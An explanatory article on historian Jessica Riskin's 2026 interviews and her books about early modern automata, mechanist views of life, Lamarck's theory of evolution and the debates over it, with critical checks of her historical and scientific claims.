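# Jessica Riskin's interviews and talks on automata, mechanism and artificial intelligence

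## Who is Jessica Riskin, and where has she spoken about machines and life?

Jessica Riskin is an American historian of science and a professor of history at Stanford University. She studies how people have explained living things, especially how they have used machines to do so since the seventeenth century, first clocks, fountains with moving statues and mechanical animals, and later looms and computers. Her book *The Restless Clock* (2016) traces a long argument over whether outside forces design and move living things or living things make and change themselves. *The Power of Life* (2026) is about the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1744–1829), who held the second view and published a theory of evolution half a century before Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Riskin has discussed both books on podcasts and in front of audiences, including several appearances in the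 spring of 2026, when the Lamarck book was new.

### Automaton, mechanism, agency

An automaton (plural automata) is a machine that moves by itself, often built to look like an animal or a person. The French engineer Jacques Vaucanson built a famous mechanical duck in 1738. According to Stanford News Service's *Jessica Riskin*, an early profile of her work, the duck could move its wings, stand up, sit down, preen and drink, and it seemed to eat, digest and defecate. Parisians flocked to see it even though Vaucanson charged about a week's wages for admission. Machines of this quality were rare, but Riskin told the physicist Sean Carroll, on his podcast *Mindscape*, that automata, clocks and water-driven organs were common in early modern Europe, in churches and on the estates of the rich.

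Mechanism is the view that material parts in motion can explain living things, as they explain a machine. The seventeenth-century English physician William Harvey gave a mechanist explanation when he compared the heart to a pump. One can reason this way without believing that an animal literally is a pump or a clock. Riskin made that point to Carroll about the philosopher René Descartes, who described the body as machinery. On her reading, Descartes thought one could try to understand the bodies of animals and people as arrangements of material parts, as one would a machine, but he did not think that animals or people "genuinely were clockwork".

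Stanford News' *What do human beings and machines have in common* (2016) reports Riskin's view that people have compared living things to machines for centuries but have meant very different things by it. Harvey is an example. University of Chicago Press' *August excerpt* (2016), a passage from Riskin's *The Restless Clock* posted online, describes him watching a chick develop in the egg. Events followed one another in a fixed order, and Harvey likened this to one wheel moving another in an automaton. A pump keeps doing the same job, while an embryo turns into something else, so Harvey's second comparison requires a machine to do much more than his first. Riskin counts him among the holdouts who wanted the machinery of the body to be active and lifelike, with matter, feeling and will still joined together.

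Mechanism also began as a view of much more than animals. According to a profile on *The Human Evolution Blog*, quoted in the University of Chicago Press's round-up of press coverage, Descartes, Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle described the whole world as a machine like a great clock, and their model of science relied on a supernatural God. This matters a great deal to Riskin's history because a clock normally has a clockmaker.

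Agency, the last of the terms, is the capacity to act and cause change from within. A giraffe that stretches its neck toward high leaves has agency, but a stone kicked down a path does not. Agency need not involve conscious choice. Riskin credits Lamarck with spreading "creative agency" through the entire living world, yet in his theory, as she described it to Carroll, the simplest organisms respond to their surroundings in very rudimentary ways, and acts of will appear only at the level of birds and mammals.

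Riskin's argument with modern biology starts with agency. *The restless clock* (Riskin, 2016) opens with a chapter on "the problem of agency in nature and science", and she has continued to write about the problem since. In the abstract of a 2024 article on Darwin, she describes him as torn between a mechanist rule that banished agency from nature and an opposite impulse to make agency "synonymous with life".

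### Career and books

Jessica Riskin earned a degree in history and science at Harvard in 1988 and a doctorate in history at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1995, according to her Stanford University faculty profile, *Jessica Riskin*. She taught at Iowa State University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before moving to Stanford in 2001, and has been the Frances and Charles Field Professor of History since 2021. She is a historian of early modern science by training, and much of her teaching is on the Scientific Revolution. She is also affiliated with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology.

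Her first book, *Science in the Age of Sensibility* (2002), was about the sciences of the French Enlightenment and won the American Historical Association's J. Russell Major Prize for the best book in English on French history. By then she was already writing about automata. In 2002 she wrote a French magazine article with the duck, the man and the robot in its title, and in 2003 she published two scholarly articles on eighteenth-century machines, "The Defecating Duck, or, the Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life" and "Eighteenth-Century Wetware".

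Also in 2003, Riskin organised a workshop at Stanford on the history and philosophy of artificial life, meaning attempts to build or simulate living things. In 2007 she edited *Genesis Redux*, a collection of essays on the same subject, and contributed a chapter. Her interest in present-day machines therefore goes back well before the current excitement about artificial intelligence, and she came to it through studying the eighteenth century. With the historian Mario Biagioli, she also edited *Nature Engaged* (2012), a collection about how people have practised science from the Renaissance to the present, which includes her essay "Machines in the Garden".

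Riskin reused that title for the second chapter of *The Restless Clock*, and the title of her 2010 essay "The Adventures of Mr. Machine" for the sixth. So the book was more than a decade in the making, and she had tried out parts of it on specialists first. It has eleven chapters and more than five hundred pages, and moves from the garden machines of early modern Europe through Descartes, the first androids and Darwin to the life sciences of the twentieth century. The American Philosophical Society awarded it the Patrick Suppes Prize in the History of Science in 2021 and elected Riskin a member in 2026.

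### How one book led to the next

Riskin told Carroll that *The Power of Life* came "directly out of" *The Restless Clock*. In the final stages of the earlier book, she saw that Lamarck, who was in it only "a little bit", should have had a huge part. She had come to think of him as the hero of the tradition she most wanted to recover, which credits organisms with a creative power of their own. She recalled thinking, "This book should have been about Lamarck." She had already spent too long on it to start again, so she decided to write a separate book about him.

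The earlier book's table of contents supports her account. Its chapter titles name Thomas Henry Huxley, Descartes and Darwin, but not Lamarck. Her later publications turn toward him. In 2023 she published an article in the journal *Biosemiotics* in which she put questions drawn from "Lamarck's Life-Made World" to two present-day theorists of evolution, Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg. The article on Darwin and agency followed in 2024, and the biography in 2026.

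*The Restless Clock* and *The Power of Life* are Riskin's second and third books as sole author, or her fourth and fifth counting edited volumes, although Carroll introduced them as her first and second. *The Restless Clock* follows an argument through several centuries and many people, while *The Power of Life* follows Lamarck, a soldier turned botanist. During the French Revolution, he had to settle for the lowliest zoology chair at the new Museum of Natural History in Paris, as professor of insects and worms. Riskin wanted to call the book *The Professor of Insects and Worms*, but her editor did not like the title. The one they settled on translates Lamarck's phrase *le pouvoir de la vie*, his name for a force within living matter that makes it grow more complex. Riskin says he meant a material force, comparable to gravity and electricity in the physics of his time.

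Riskin had nearly finished the history when she settled on Lamarck as its central figure. That counts somewhat in her favour, because it means she did not go looking for a history to support a defence of him. But when she retells the argument of *The Restless Clock* in 2026, she presents Lamarck as its culmination, which the 2016 book did not do. Anyone who knows only the recent talks will probably overestimate how much of the book's argument rested on him.

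### Interviews and talks

Riskin's conversations and public events with a known date all belong to 2026:

- 23 March 2026: Carroll's *Mindscape*, a long interview on both books. Carroll publishes the audio and a full transcript.
- 24 March 2026: a talk at Harvard with Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science there.
- 7 April 2026: the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in San Francisco.
- 9 June 2026: a livestream by *The Hinternet*, the online magazine that the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu founded.

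She has also been a guest on three podcasts: *New Books Network*, which features interviews with scholarly authors about their books; *Talk Nerdy*, Cara Santa Maria's science show; and *Drafting the Past*, which is about how historians write.

The *Mindscape* interview is especially useful on machines because Carroll begins with the older book. He and Riskin spend more than twenty minutes on automata, Descartes, the idea that the order of living things proves a designer, and what Darwin took from each side before Carroll asks who Lamarck was. Carroll admits that he had wrongly taken the mechanists for the secular camp and their opponents for the theological one, and Riskin replies that this is exactly the mistake she wants to correct. In his introduction he says that she wants to rehabilitate Lamarck "a little bit", and he sees her as seeking a change of emphasis more than making any particular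 scientific claim.

The transcript contains slips. Explaining why the Catholic Church once needed astronomers, Riskin says Easter falls on the first full moon after the first Sunday after the spring equinox. It falls on the first Sunday after the first full moon after the equinox. When discussing automatic looms, she breaks off, unsure which threads are the warp. Neither slip affects her argument, so the interviews are a good source for her reasoning, but names, dates and technical details are best checked against her books.

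At least one recording of Riskin dates from the period of *The Restless Clock*. On its catalogue page for the book, the University of Chicago Press (2016) links to a video of her discussing it and describes her history as relevant to current debates in evolutionary biology, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. *Stanford News* published its feature on 4 April 2016, and the publisher's blog posted the extract on Harvey that August.

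### The question of *Entitled Opinions*

Riskin's name does not appear in three guest lists for *Entitled Opinions*, a talk show on literature and ideas that the Dante scholar Robert Harrison records at KZSU, Stanford's radio station. She would be an obvious guest, since she works on the same campus. Play Podcasts' *Entitled Opinions (about Life and Literature)* lists guests from January 2006 to April 2018. Metacast's *Entitled Opinions (about Life and Literature)* (2017) extends the record to April 2020, and the show's own archive at Entitled Opinions covers January 2024 into 2026.

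Harrison discussed related subjects with other guests. Play Podcasts lists a June 2014 episode with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum on artificial intelligence, and the show's archive lists a February 2024 episode with David Bates on "The Artificiality of Natural Intelligence". For the first season, in 2005, Online Archive of California's *Program Audio* lists subjects but not guests. The subject for 28 September 2005 is "The Enlightenment". Riskin studies that period, but so do several of her Stanford colleagues, and nothing in the entry connects her with the episode.

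If Riskin did record an episode, it most likely dates from 2005, from between May 2020 and December 2023, or from later in 2026. Its title and contents are unknown.

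## What does she say the early automata were, and what did they lead to?

In her essay *Machines in the Garden* (2019), part of the collection *Renaissance Futurities*, Riskin calls the Catholic Church the main patron of lifelike machines in late medieval and early modern Europe. At Boxley Abbey in Kent, pilgrims came to see the Rood of Grace, a crucifix whose Christ rolled its eyes, moved its lips and frowned or smiled when someone pulled strings made of hair. The Bretzelmann, a bearded figure attached to the organ of Strasbourg Cathedral, drowned out the hymns at Pentecost with insults and rude songs. Church clocks had mechanical roosters that crowed and three Magi that bowed to the Virgin.

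Riskin thinks few worshippers took any of this for a miracle. Local clockmakers and carpenters built the figures, and people at the time reported as much laughter as awe. On her account, Protestant reformers introduced the idea that a mechanical icon must be a deception. In 1538 one of them found old wire and rotten sticks in the back of the Rood and showed them to the crowd at Maidstone market. The figure was later torn apart and burned in London. The contemporary chronicler Charles Wriothesley wrote that people had believed God moved it, but he was repeating the reformers' case against the monks, so he is a poor witness to what pilgrims thought. Riskin's reading also rests on inference.

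### Gardens that soaked their guests

The other main setting for automata was the grounds of palaces and rich estates, where water drove most of them and much of the fun was in drenching visitors. The account books of the chateau of Hesdin, in northern France, record such "frolicsome engines" from 1299. Riskin (2016) writes in *Frolicsome Engines*, an essay on the prehistory of artificial intelligence, that by 1580 they were so common that the travelling essayist Michel de Montaigne was bored with them.

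The tricks were often simple. The English diarist John Evelyn described a chair with a cushion full of water and a pipe running up its back to a carved lion's head. When someone sat down, their weight squeezed the water up the pipe and out of the lion's mouth onto their neck.

The machines Riskin saw at Salzburg belong to this tradition. She told Carroll that she went there with her young son, who was enthralled by gargoyles that stuck out their tongues and a chair that grabbed whoever sat in it. Her chapter in *Renaissance Futurities* describes the waterworks at Hellbrunn, the palace that Archbishop Markus Sittikus built outside the city between 1612 and 1619. The grounds still have stone benches with hidden spouts, a gargoyle with rolling eyes, and small grottoes where a miller grinds wheat and Perseus frees Andromeda from the dragon. The largest attraction, a mechanical town square with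 more than a hundred moving figures, dates from 1752, so visitors today see a mixture of machines from Descartes's time and later additions.

Riskin says the jokes show that these machines were surprising, playful and apparently wilful, whereas people now use "mechanical" to mean rigid and mindless. She thinks visitors laughed because the machines seemed alive, and she contrasts this with the philosopher Henri Bergson's theory, from around 1900, that people laugh when a person behaves like a machine.

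Visitors set off some of the machines themselves, as with Evelyn's chair, but others relied on a person out of sight to turn a tap. A guest who felt that a statue had noticed him might well have been noticed by that person. The future Louis XIII grew up with the grottoes of Saint-Germain-en-Laye, outside Paris, and his doctor's diary shows that as a small boy he worked the taps himself and sprayed everyone in reach.

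### Did Descartes see the grottoes?

The Italian engineer Tommaso Francini built the Saint-Germain grottoes for Henri IV, Louis's father. Neptune rode in a chariot drawn by seahorses, Orpheus played his lyre while animals and trees leaned toward him, and blacksmiths hammered at an anvil before squirting the audience. Riskin thinks machines like these encouraged Descartes to explain living bodies as machinery. She told Carroll that he was struck by how the figures seemed to react to one another and to him.

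It is uncertain whether Descartes saw the Saint-Germain figures himself. "He probably... I don't know. We don't know," Riskin said in the interview, before settling again on "probably". Ten years earlier, in *Frolicsome Engines*, she had written that he "almost certainly" went. The evidence is circumstantial. He lived for a time at Saint-Germain, as History Today's *God's Machines* also records, and he wrote about such grottoes in detail, including a Diana who flees when someone steps inside. Riskin's catalogue of the Saint-Germain figures includes a Neptune but no Diana, though it may not be complete.

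Her larger argument does not depend on the visit. In *Wonders never cease* (2001), the historian Simon Werrett argued that Descartes took his clockwork picture of nature and the body from the kind of garden machinery that the engineers Salomon and Isaac de Caus designed. He traced Descartes's explanation of the rainbow to the same gardens, where fountains made artificial rainbows. Salomon published a treatise in 1615 on how hydraulic grottoes worked, so a philosopher could have studied them without visiting one.

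### The owl and the birds

One of the de Caus machines is Riskin's favourite illustration of how an automaton worked. Small mechanical birds flutter and sing until an owl turns toward them, then stay silent until it turns away. In *Renaissance Fun*, a study of Renaissance stage and garden machinery, Steadman (2021) identifies the design as Theorem 15 in the *Pneumatics* of Hero of Alexandria, a Greek engineer of the first century AD. Steadman also identifies it as the model for the Fountain of the Owl at the Villa d'Este, near Rome. Montaigne saw that fountain on his travels.

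Riskin credits the design to Isaac de Caus in the interview and to Salomon in her chapter. Isaac, a younger relative, republished many of Salomon's designs in the 1640s, which probably accounts for the two names. As she describes it, the machine works like this:

1. Running water turns a water wheel, and the wheel turns a barrel with pegs sticking out of it.
2. As the barrel revolves, the pegs trigger valves in a set of pipes.
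3. The pipes make the birds move and sing. (In a similar fountain of 1588, falling water pushed air up through little flutes inside the birds.)
4. The owl meanwhile pivots. When it faces the birds, the mechanism brakes and they freeze.
5. The owl turns away, the brake comes off and the birds start again.

One water wheel drives the whole scene, and the designer has timed the birds' silence to coincide with the owl's stare. The birds look afraid to a spectator, although they do not detect the owl. Hero had produced similar effects with siphons, which fill and then suddenly empty. The barrel gave de Caus a more flexible way to arrange a long sequence of movements.

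It is a program in the sense that the pegs store a series of instructions, separate from the power that carries them out. If the builder moves the pegs, the same water wheel and pipes give a different performance. Evelyn explained how to make a barrel whose pegs could be rearranged. The maker divides it into 24 measures of eight spaces each and bores a hole at each of the 192 positions around the barrel. Loose pegs, kept in a drawer like a printer's type, go into whichever holes the tune requires. Each position either has a peg or doesn't, which Riskin compares to the holes and blanks of a punched card, or to ones and zeroes.

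On *Mindscape*, Riskin called the barrels "the programming devices of the early modern period" without qualification. In the essay, she writes that "programming" is strictly an anachronism, because nobody thought in terms of programming or information until the middle of the twentieth century. A barrel also runs through its pegs in a fixed order and cannot choose between two courses according to what has just happened, as a computer program can.

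### From barrel to computer

Riskin sees a continuous line of development from these barrels to the automatic loom, then to punched cards, Charles Babbage's calculating engines and the modern computer. Some of these links are better supported than others.

Riskin dates the arrival of the pegged barrel to the sixteenth century, but Steadman describes an automatic flute player, designed by the Banū Mūsà brothers in Baghdad in the ninth century, that already used a revolving cylinder with pins. The barrel did come into wide use in European gardens and organs in the decades around 1600, as Riskin says.

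Riskin is right to connect musical machines with looms. To weave a pattern, a loom has to raise some of the lengthwise threads and leave the others down, in a different combination for each row. Basile Bouchon, an organ builder's son, used a roll of perforated paper to make this selection in Lyon in 1725. Makers of musical barrels already marked out their tunes on squared paper before placing the pins, so he had only to punch holes in the paper and use the paper itself to select the threads. Other Lyon weavers soon replaced the roll with cards. Vaucanson, the maker of the duck, later inspected the French silk industry and built an automatic loom in the 1740s. Joseph-Marie Jacquard's loom of 1804 made punched cards a commercial success.

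Riskin mistakenly told Carroll that Babbage designed both the Difference Engine and the Analytical Engine on the model of the automatic loom, a claim she also makes in *Frolicsome Engines*. It is true only of the Analytical Engine. Babbage began the Difference Engine in the early 1820s to calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition. It had no cards, and its gears could follow only that one method. He started on the Analytical Engine in 1834 and borrowed Jacquard's cards to specify which operations it would perform and on which numbers. Ada Lovelace, who published notes on the machine in 1843, identified the cards as what distinguished it from the Difference Engine.

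Riskin also writes that ideas about the division of labour lay behind both the looms and Babbage's engines, since each was meant to separate mindless work from intelligent work. This fits the Difference Engine. Babbage admired a French project that had split the making of tables into steps so simple that people who knew only addition and subtraction could do most of them. A second point in her favour is that Babbage planned to use barrels with movable studs to control the small steps of each calculation in the Analytical Engine. The pegged barrel therefore reached his design directly as well as through the loom, which is a better link than the one she gives.

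The last part of the line Riskin draws, from Babbage to the modern computer, is the weakest. Babbage never completed the Analytical Engine, and punched cards came into twentieth-century computing mainly through the machines Herman Hollerith built to count the 1890 United States census. The theory of computing has different origins. Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* traces it to the philosopher Leibniz, who wanted a universal symbolic language for reasoning, and to Alan Turing, who took up the mathematical part of that problem in the 1930s. Turing worked out the idea of a universal computer while proving that no general procedure can decide whether any given mathematical statement is true. Riskin's line is a good history of one technique, storing instructions as a pattern of pegs or holes, but it does not explain where the idea of computation came from.

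### Vaucanson's duck

Until about 1730, most automata only looked as if they were doing something. A figure might hold a flute to its lips while a hidden organ played. Riskin credits Vaucanson with the first machines that performed the task they appeared to perform. His flute player had flexible lips, jointed fingers, and bellows for lungs that blew at three different pressures. It played a real flute, and visitors could bring their own.

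Vaucanson's duck did not really digest its food. The grain it swallowed stayed hidden at the front, and Vaucanson had loaded what it excreted into the rear beforehand. Riskin nonetheless places the duck at the start of a serious tradition. The abstract of *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life* (Riskin, 2003) reads, "We remain in an age that it inaugurated." In the article she treats Vaucanson's automata as entertainments but also as experiments to test which functions of a living creature a machine could reproduce, and what the attempt might reveal about the creature.

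That description suits the flute player better than the duck. To make a machine play a flute, Vaucanson had to find out what a flautist's breath and lips do, and a wrong answer would have produced wrong notes. The duck was preloaded, so it could not fail in that way and revealed nothing about digestion. It did show how much people wanted to know whether digestion was mechanical. In an early interview for Stanford University, Riskin said that audiences knew the duck was not alive but "thought that you might one day be able really to produce an artificial creature". Their close resemblance to present-day researchers in artificial life had surprised her most.

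None of Vaucanson's automata survive. Riskin followed the "clockmakers route" through the Swiss mountains to see similar machines that still work, according to Stanford University (2016). The most famous are at Neuchâtel, where three figures that the Jaquet-Droz family made in the 1770s perform. One, a boy at a desk, can write any message of up to forty characters.

Riskin's best evidence that ideas about machines change is the chess-playing "Turk", a bigger fraud than the duck. The Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1769, and it toured Europe and America with a succession of human players hidden in its pedestal. Edgar Allan Poe recognised the fraud in 1836, but his reasoning now seems odd. He thought a machine could calculate, because each step of a calculation is fixed in advance, but could not play chess, because it would have to respond to its opponent. When Riskin assigned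 Poe's essay to engineering students, they could not see why a machine should be unable to respond, and she notes that Descartes would have agreed with them.

### Harpsichords and vibrating strings

Carroll suggested that people's metaphors for life follow the technology around them, and Riskin agreed: "We draw on the machines or the models that are around us." She gave the example of "Homo Musicus", a dissertation by her former doctoral student Halley Barnet. It is about eighteenth-century writers who used clavichords, harpsichords, cellos and vibrating strings as models of living beings, much as people now use computers.

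The best-known example comes from the French philosopher Denis Diderot, who in a dialogue of 1769 compared a person to a harpsichord that can feel and remember. A plucked string keeps sounding for a while, and Diderot used this to explain how an impression stays in the mind. A vibrating string can also set another going at a distance, and he suggested that one idea calls up another in the same way. The senses are the keys, and both the world and the harpsichord itself can strike them.

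Clocks were just as common as harpsichords in 1769, so availability alone cannot explain why Diderot chose the harpsichord. He wanted a material model for feeling and memory, and a resonating string suited that purpose better than a turning wheel.

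## Is a living thing a passive machine or one that makes itself?

Diderot could compare a person to a harpsichord because he had given up the idea of an immaterial soul. Riskin told Carroll how philosophers came to abandon it. Aristotle explained the differences between living things by three kinds of soul. Plants have a vegetative soul, which makes them grow. Animals also have a sensitive soul, which lets them perceive, and people have a rational soul in addition to both. Descartes kept only the rational soul and thought that matter alone could account for growth and sensation. About a century later, the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, Diderot and others dropped the rational soul too, and tried to explain human beings entirely in terms of moving parts.

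Riskin describes two explanations of how an organism's parts came to be so well arranged. In what she calls passive mechanism, something outside the organism put them together, as a clockmaker assembles a clock, and the organism then just runs. In active mechanism, the parts arranged themselves, and the organism keeps remaking itself. Neither explanation requires a soul. The historian Jackson Lears, in a *Baffler* essay quoted in University of Chicago Press' *The Restless Clock in the Baffler and TLS*, argues that people who know only the passive kind think they must choose between reducing everything to inert matter and believing in an immaterial mind.

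### Paley's watch

The argument from design is the claim that the machine-like order of living things proves an intelligent designer. Riskin dates it too late when she calls it a seventeenth-century idea, since Cicero had already used sundials and water clocks to argue for a divine mind. The English naturalist John Ray and the chemist Robert Boyle developed the argument in far more detail. They and their followers closely studied the eye and the bodies of insects because they took every fine mechanism they found as further evidence of God.

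William Paley published the most famous version of the argument from design in 1802. He argued that someone who kicks a stone while crossing a heath may suppose it has always been there, but someone who finds a watch knows it must have had a maker. Riskin objects that Paley assumes the watch just lies there like the stone. "What if it yelped and scuttled away?" she asked Carroll. The finder might then think it had got there by itself.

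This is a good joke, but it doesn't refute Paley. In his next chapter he imagined that the watch made other watches like itself, and he thought this would only increase the finder's admiration for its designer. A watch that could run away would presumably have impressed him even more. His argument fails only if the watches can differ slightly from the ones that made them and change a great deal over a very long time. Riskin knows this, and she credits La Mettrie and Diderot with starting to imagine such a history and Lamarck with turning it into a theory.

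### Lamarck's alternative

Riskin told Carroll that Lamarck's history of life begins when heat or electricity acts on lifeless matter and produces the simplest organisms. The power of life then makes their descendants more complex. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Diving into the mind of pioneering French biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck* (2026), an extract from her book, adds an "inner feeling of existence" to this force. In Lamarck's theory, that feeling turns the needs of more complex animals into movement.

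Animals' habits also shape their bodies. Shorebirds want food from the water but don't like being in it, so they stretch their legs to stay dry. Ducks and swans like the water and only reach down into it, so they develop long necks but not long legs. Each effort alters the body slightly, the offspring inherit the change, and the changes add up over thousands of generations.

Lamarck also thought that only living things can compose. They build themselves out of the elements, and their remains and products form much of the earth's surface, as in the White Cliffs of Dover. Riskin recounts in *Lamarck's Prediction* that when he tried to present this idea at the National Institute in Paris, his colleagues heckled him until he gave up. In *What Lamarck's Giraffe Got Right*, she says the idea comes "pretty close" to present-day geology. Early organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen, and many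 minerals could not have formed without it.

The contrast with Paley explains why Riskin says that passive mechanism came out of theology. If a watch is passive, its purposes must belong to someone else. In her view, a biologist who removes the watchmaker but still treats living things as passive watches has kept part of the theology. Lamarck tried to do without the watchmaker from the start. His *Zoological Philosophy* (1809) does grant that nothing exists except by the will of a "sublime Author", but this Author has nothing to do once nature is running, so the contrast with Paley still holds.

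### Is Richard Dawkins Paley's heir?

Charles Darwin said that as a student he could almost recite Paley by heart. On Riskin's reading, he later put natural selection where Paley had God, but he also adopted Lamarck's idea of the active organism, and he never chose between the two. The neo-Darwinists kept natural selection in God's place and dropped the active organism. This is why Riskin, as shorthand, calls the biologist Richard Dawkins Paley's heir, although she adds that "he doesn't see it that way".

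Dawkins partly agrees. He took the title of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) from Paley, whom he admired for seeing how much explaining living things require, but he thought Paley's answer was completely wrong. Natural selection has no foresight or plan. Individuals vary, some of the variation is heritable, and those whose traits suit their surroundings leave more offspring. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne makes the same point in *More misguided critique of the modern theory of evolution* (2026), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He compares nature with pigeon breeding and notes that in the wild the sorting happens without a breeder deciding which birds to mate.

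This is a good answer to the charge that neo-Darwinism assigns agency to an external God. Natural selection is the overall result of what happens to organisms as they feed, flee, mate and die, so it is neither an agent nor outside them in the way a watchmaker is outside a watch.

Riskin's criticism of how neo-Darwinists describe animals is better supported. She says that they slid from denying that organisms direct their own evolution to treating their behaviour as passive too. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), for example, Dawkins called living things "survival machines" and robot vehicles for their genes. He also inherited Paley's question of why organisms look designed, which leads him to treat an organism mainly as a product. But neo-Darwinism doesn't require treating organisms as passive. Dawkins himself discusses in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) how the dams that beavers build affect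 which genes survive.

### What "Lamarck was right" means

*The Power of Life* ends with the sentence "Lamarck was right." Riskin told Carroll she meant only that animal behaviour helps shape the course of evolution, not that Darwin was wrong. She went further in an interview with Julien Crockett for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, reposted as La Vie Zine's *A Purposeful Account of Life* (2026). There she said Lamarck was right to credit living beings with agency, because they "act purposefully" and what they do affects both evolution and their surroundings. Few biologists would dispute what she told Carroll, but it is harder to accept that all living beings act purposefully, since that includes algae as well as giraffes.

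She is right that Darwin shared Lamarck's best-known belief, that animals strengthen some organs by use and weaken others by disuse, and that offspring inherit the effects. George Levine, a literary scholar who has written several books on Darwin, points out in Skeptic's *Was Lamarck Right About Evolution?* that "use and disuse" appears even in the famous last paragraph of *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin later proposed a mechanism for this inheritance, in which parts of the body shed tiny particles, which he called gemmules, that collect in the reproductive organs. Coyne says that Darwin mentioned the inheritance of acquired characteristics "briefly", but Darwin did more than mention it, since he invented a theory of heredity to explain it. Still, Darwin always considered natural selection the more important cause, and Levine warns that Darwin's belief in use and disuse does not make it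 true.

Coyne rejects both causes of evolution that Lamarck proposed. He cites tapeworms, which have lost nearly all their organ systems, as evidence against a drive toward complexity. That is not a strong example, since Lamarck expected unused organs to shrink. The better objection is that nobody has found such a drive. Carroll suggested that a law proposed by Michael Wong and Robert Hazen, under which functional information increases over time, might be a modern counterpart to Lamarck's idea. Riskin liked the sound of it, but a general trend toward complexity would not show that organisms contain a drive to produce it.

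### Finches, lizards and giraffes

Riskin's best evidence concerns behaviour. Peter and Rosemary Grant watched finches in the Galápagos for forty years and saw populations begin to split into separate species. The birds stopped mating with one another long before they lost the ability to do so, as occasional hybrid chicks showed, so the change in behaviour came before the genetic separation. The finches also learn their songs, mostly from their fathers, and choose mates partly by song, so one generation does pass on something it acquired. But it does so by teaching, which doesn't change the young birds' bodies.

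Martha Muñoz of Yale studied lizards in the Dominican Republic that had moved from sea level up to 3,000 metres. They warmed themselves on sunny rocks, so they did not evolve a tolerance for cold. Because they also hid from predators in the crevices, over time they evolved flat heads and short legs, which help them to hide. These changes still came about through natural selection, not through lizards passing on skulls they had flattened by squeezing into cracks.

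The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin described this kind of process in 1896 and called it organic selection. An animal takes up a new habit, the habit changes which inborn traits are useful, and individuals born with those traits leave more offspring. The lizards illustrate this much better than Levine's example of early humans discovering the use of opposable thumbs, because such thumbs evolved early in the history of primates, long before there were humans.

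Niche construction, in which animals alter their surroundings and so change the pressures on themselves and their descendants, also supports Riskin's limited claim. Coyne fully accepts it, but he says that it has long been part of modern evolutionary theory and that Lamarck had nothing to do with it. He credits his own teacher Richard Lewontin, and then John Odling-Smee and Marcus Feldman, who made it more formal. Feldman is the Stanford colleague whose work Riskin cites as a sign that Lamarck's ideas are coming back.

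The real scientific dispute between Riskin and Coyne is about epigenetic inheritance. Epigenetic marks are chemical changes around the DNA that affect how active a gene is without altering the genetic code. An animal's circumstances can change these marks, and its offspring can inherit some of them. Riskin treats this as a kind of Lamarckian inheritance. Coyne replies that marks caused by the environment disappear within a few generations and do not produce adaptations. His example is the Dutch famine of 1944–45, after which descendants of the starved suffered more disease. Some marks in plants have lasted for many generations, so Coyne overstates how quickly they fade. But Lamarck's theory requires lasting changes that make an organism better suited to its way of life, and Riskin gave Carroll no example of one.

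Riskin has helped to look for evidence for Lamarck's view in giraffes. At her suggestion, biologists compared cheek swabs from two species of giraffe and from the okapi, their short-necked relative, and found epigenetic differences among them. In March 2026 the work was still under review, and she called it "very, very preliminary". Species would be expected to differ this way anyway, because their genes differ and genes influence epigenetic marks. To support Lamarck, the researchers would have to show that stretching changed a giraffe's marks, that its calves inherited the changes, and that the calves had longer necks as a result.

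### The reviews

Critics in 2026 mostly praised the biography but disagreed about the theory. In a *Wall Street Journal* review of *The Power of Life*, quoted by Book Marks, the evolutionary biologist David Barash called Lamarck a real pioneer and Riskin an excellent stylist who "shines as a cultural historian". He agreed that Lamarck's contributions deserve recognition but still placed him "where he belongs: in Darwin's shadow". Kirkus Reviews read Riskin as building on Darwin and genetics, with Lamarck right "to a degree". The Green politician Natalie Bennett, in *Change Everything No 107* (2026), went much further and called the modern synthesis, the twentieth-century union of Darwinism and genetics, "a profoundly misleading weight around our necks".

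The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* in October under the title "Posterity Avenged Him". The title recalls Lamarck's statue in Paris, on which his daughter promises him that posterity will admire and avenge him. Coyne, the most hostile of the biologists, criticised Levine's account of the book and said he had not read the book itself.

Barash's judgement seems about right for Lamarck as a theorist. Darwin had a mechanism that works and a great deal of evidence, and Lamarck had neither. That doesn't weaken Riskin's limited claim about behaviour, which is true independently of Lamarck's work.

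### Why the passive model won

Riskin gives three explanations, each for a different period. In the nineteenth century, Lamarck's theory was associated with revolution and atheism. Napoleon despised it, and the anatomist Georges Cuvier, a devout Lutheran and Lamarck's great enemy, mocked him even in the official eulogy. Darwin worried about the association, especially because his own grandfather Erasmus had held similar views and admired the French revolutionaries. Darwin's followers wanted evolution to look sober, and a passive organism left room for a God behind the scenes.

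The German biologist August Weismann then cut the tails off several generations of mice and showed that their young still grew tails. Riskin rightly says that this refuted neither Lamarck nor Darwin, since neither thought that offspring inherit amputations, and that Weismann knew it. But Weismann also had a more serious argument, that the cells that become eggs and sperm separate early from the rest of the body, so a change in a muscle has no obvious way to reach them. After 1900, genetics explained a great deal of heredity without any such route. Riskin left this out when she told Carroll the story, which makes the victory of the passive model look more political than it was.

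Riskin attributes the twentieth-century idea that living things are passive to a wish for control. Julian Huxley, who named the modern synthesis in 1942, and many of the scientists around him wanted people to take charge of evolution. Riskin has the transcript of a 1962 conference in London at which Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, suggested, partly as a joke, that a government could put a sterilising agent in the food supply and give the antidote to people with a licence to have children. She argues that eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, was built into the idea that living things are passive. She also notices that the scientists who described people as passive contradicted themselves by expecting to seize control of heredity.

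Riskin's last explanation is the Cold War. The Soviet biologist Trofim Lysenko claimed that wheat seed treated with cold and moisture would pass on its changed growing season. Stalin backed him, and the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison. Huxley used the affair to tie Lamarck to communism, and Riskin says that research on inheritance outside the genes became difficult in the West too. She denies that Lysenko was a real Lamarckian, because he imposed the change on the wheat from outside. This argument is too convenient, since Lamarck knew that plants have no habits and thought that changes in their surroundings altered them.

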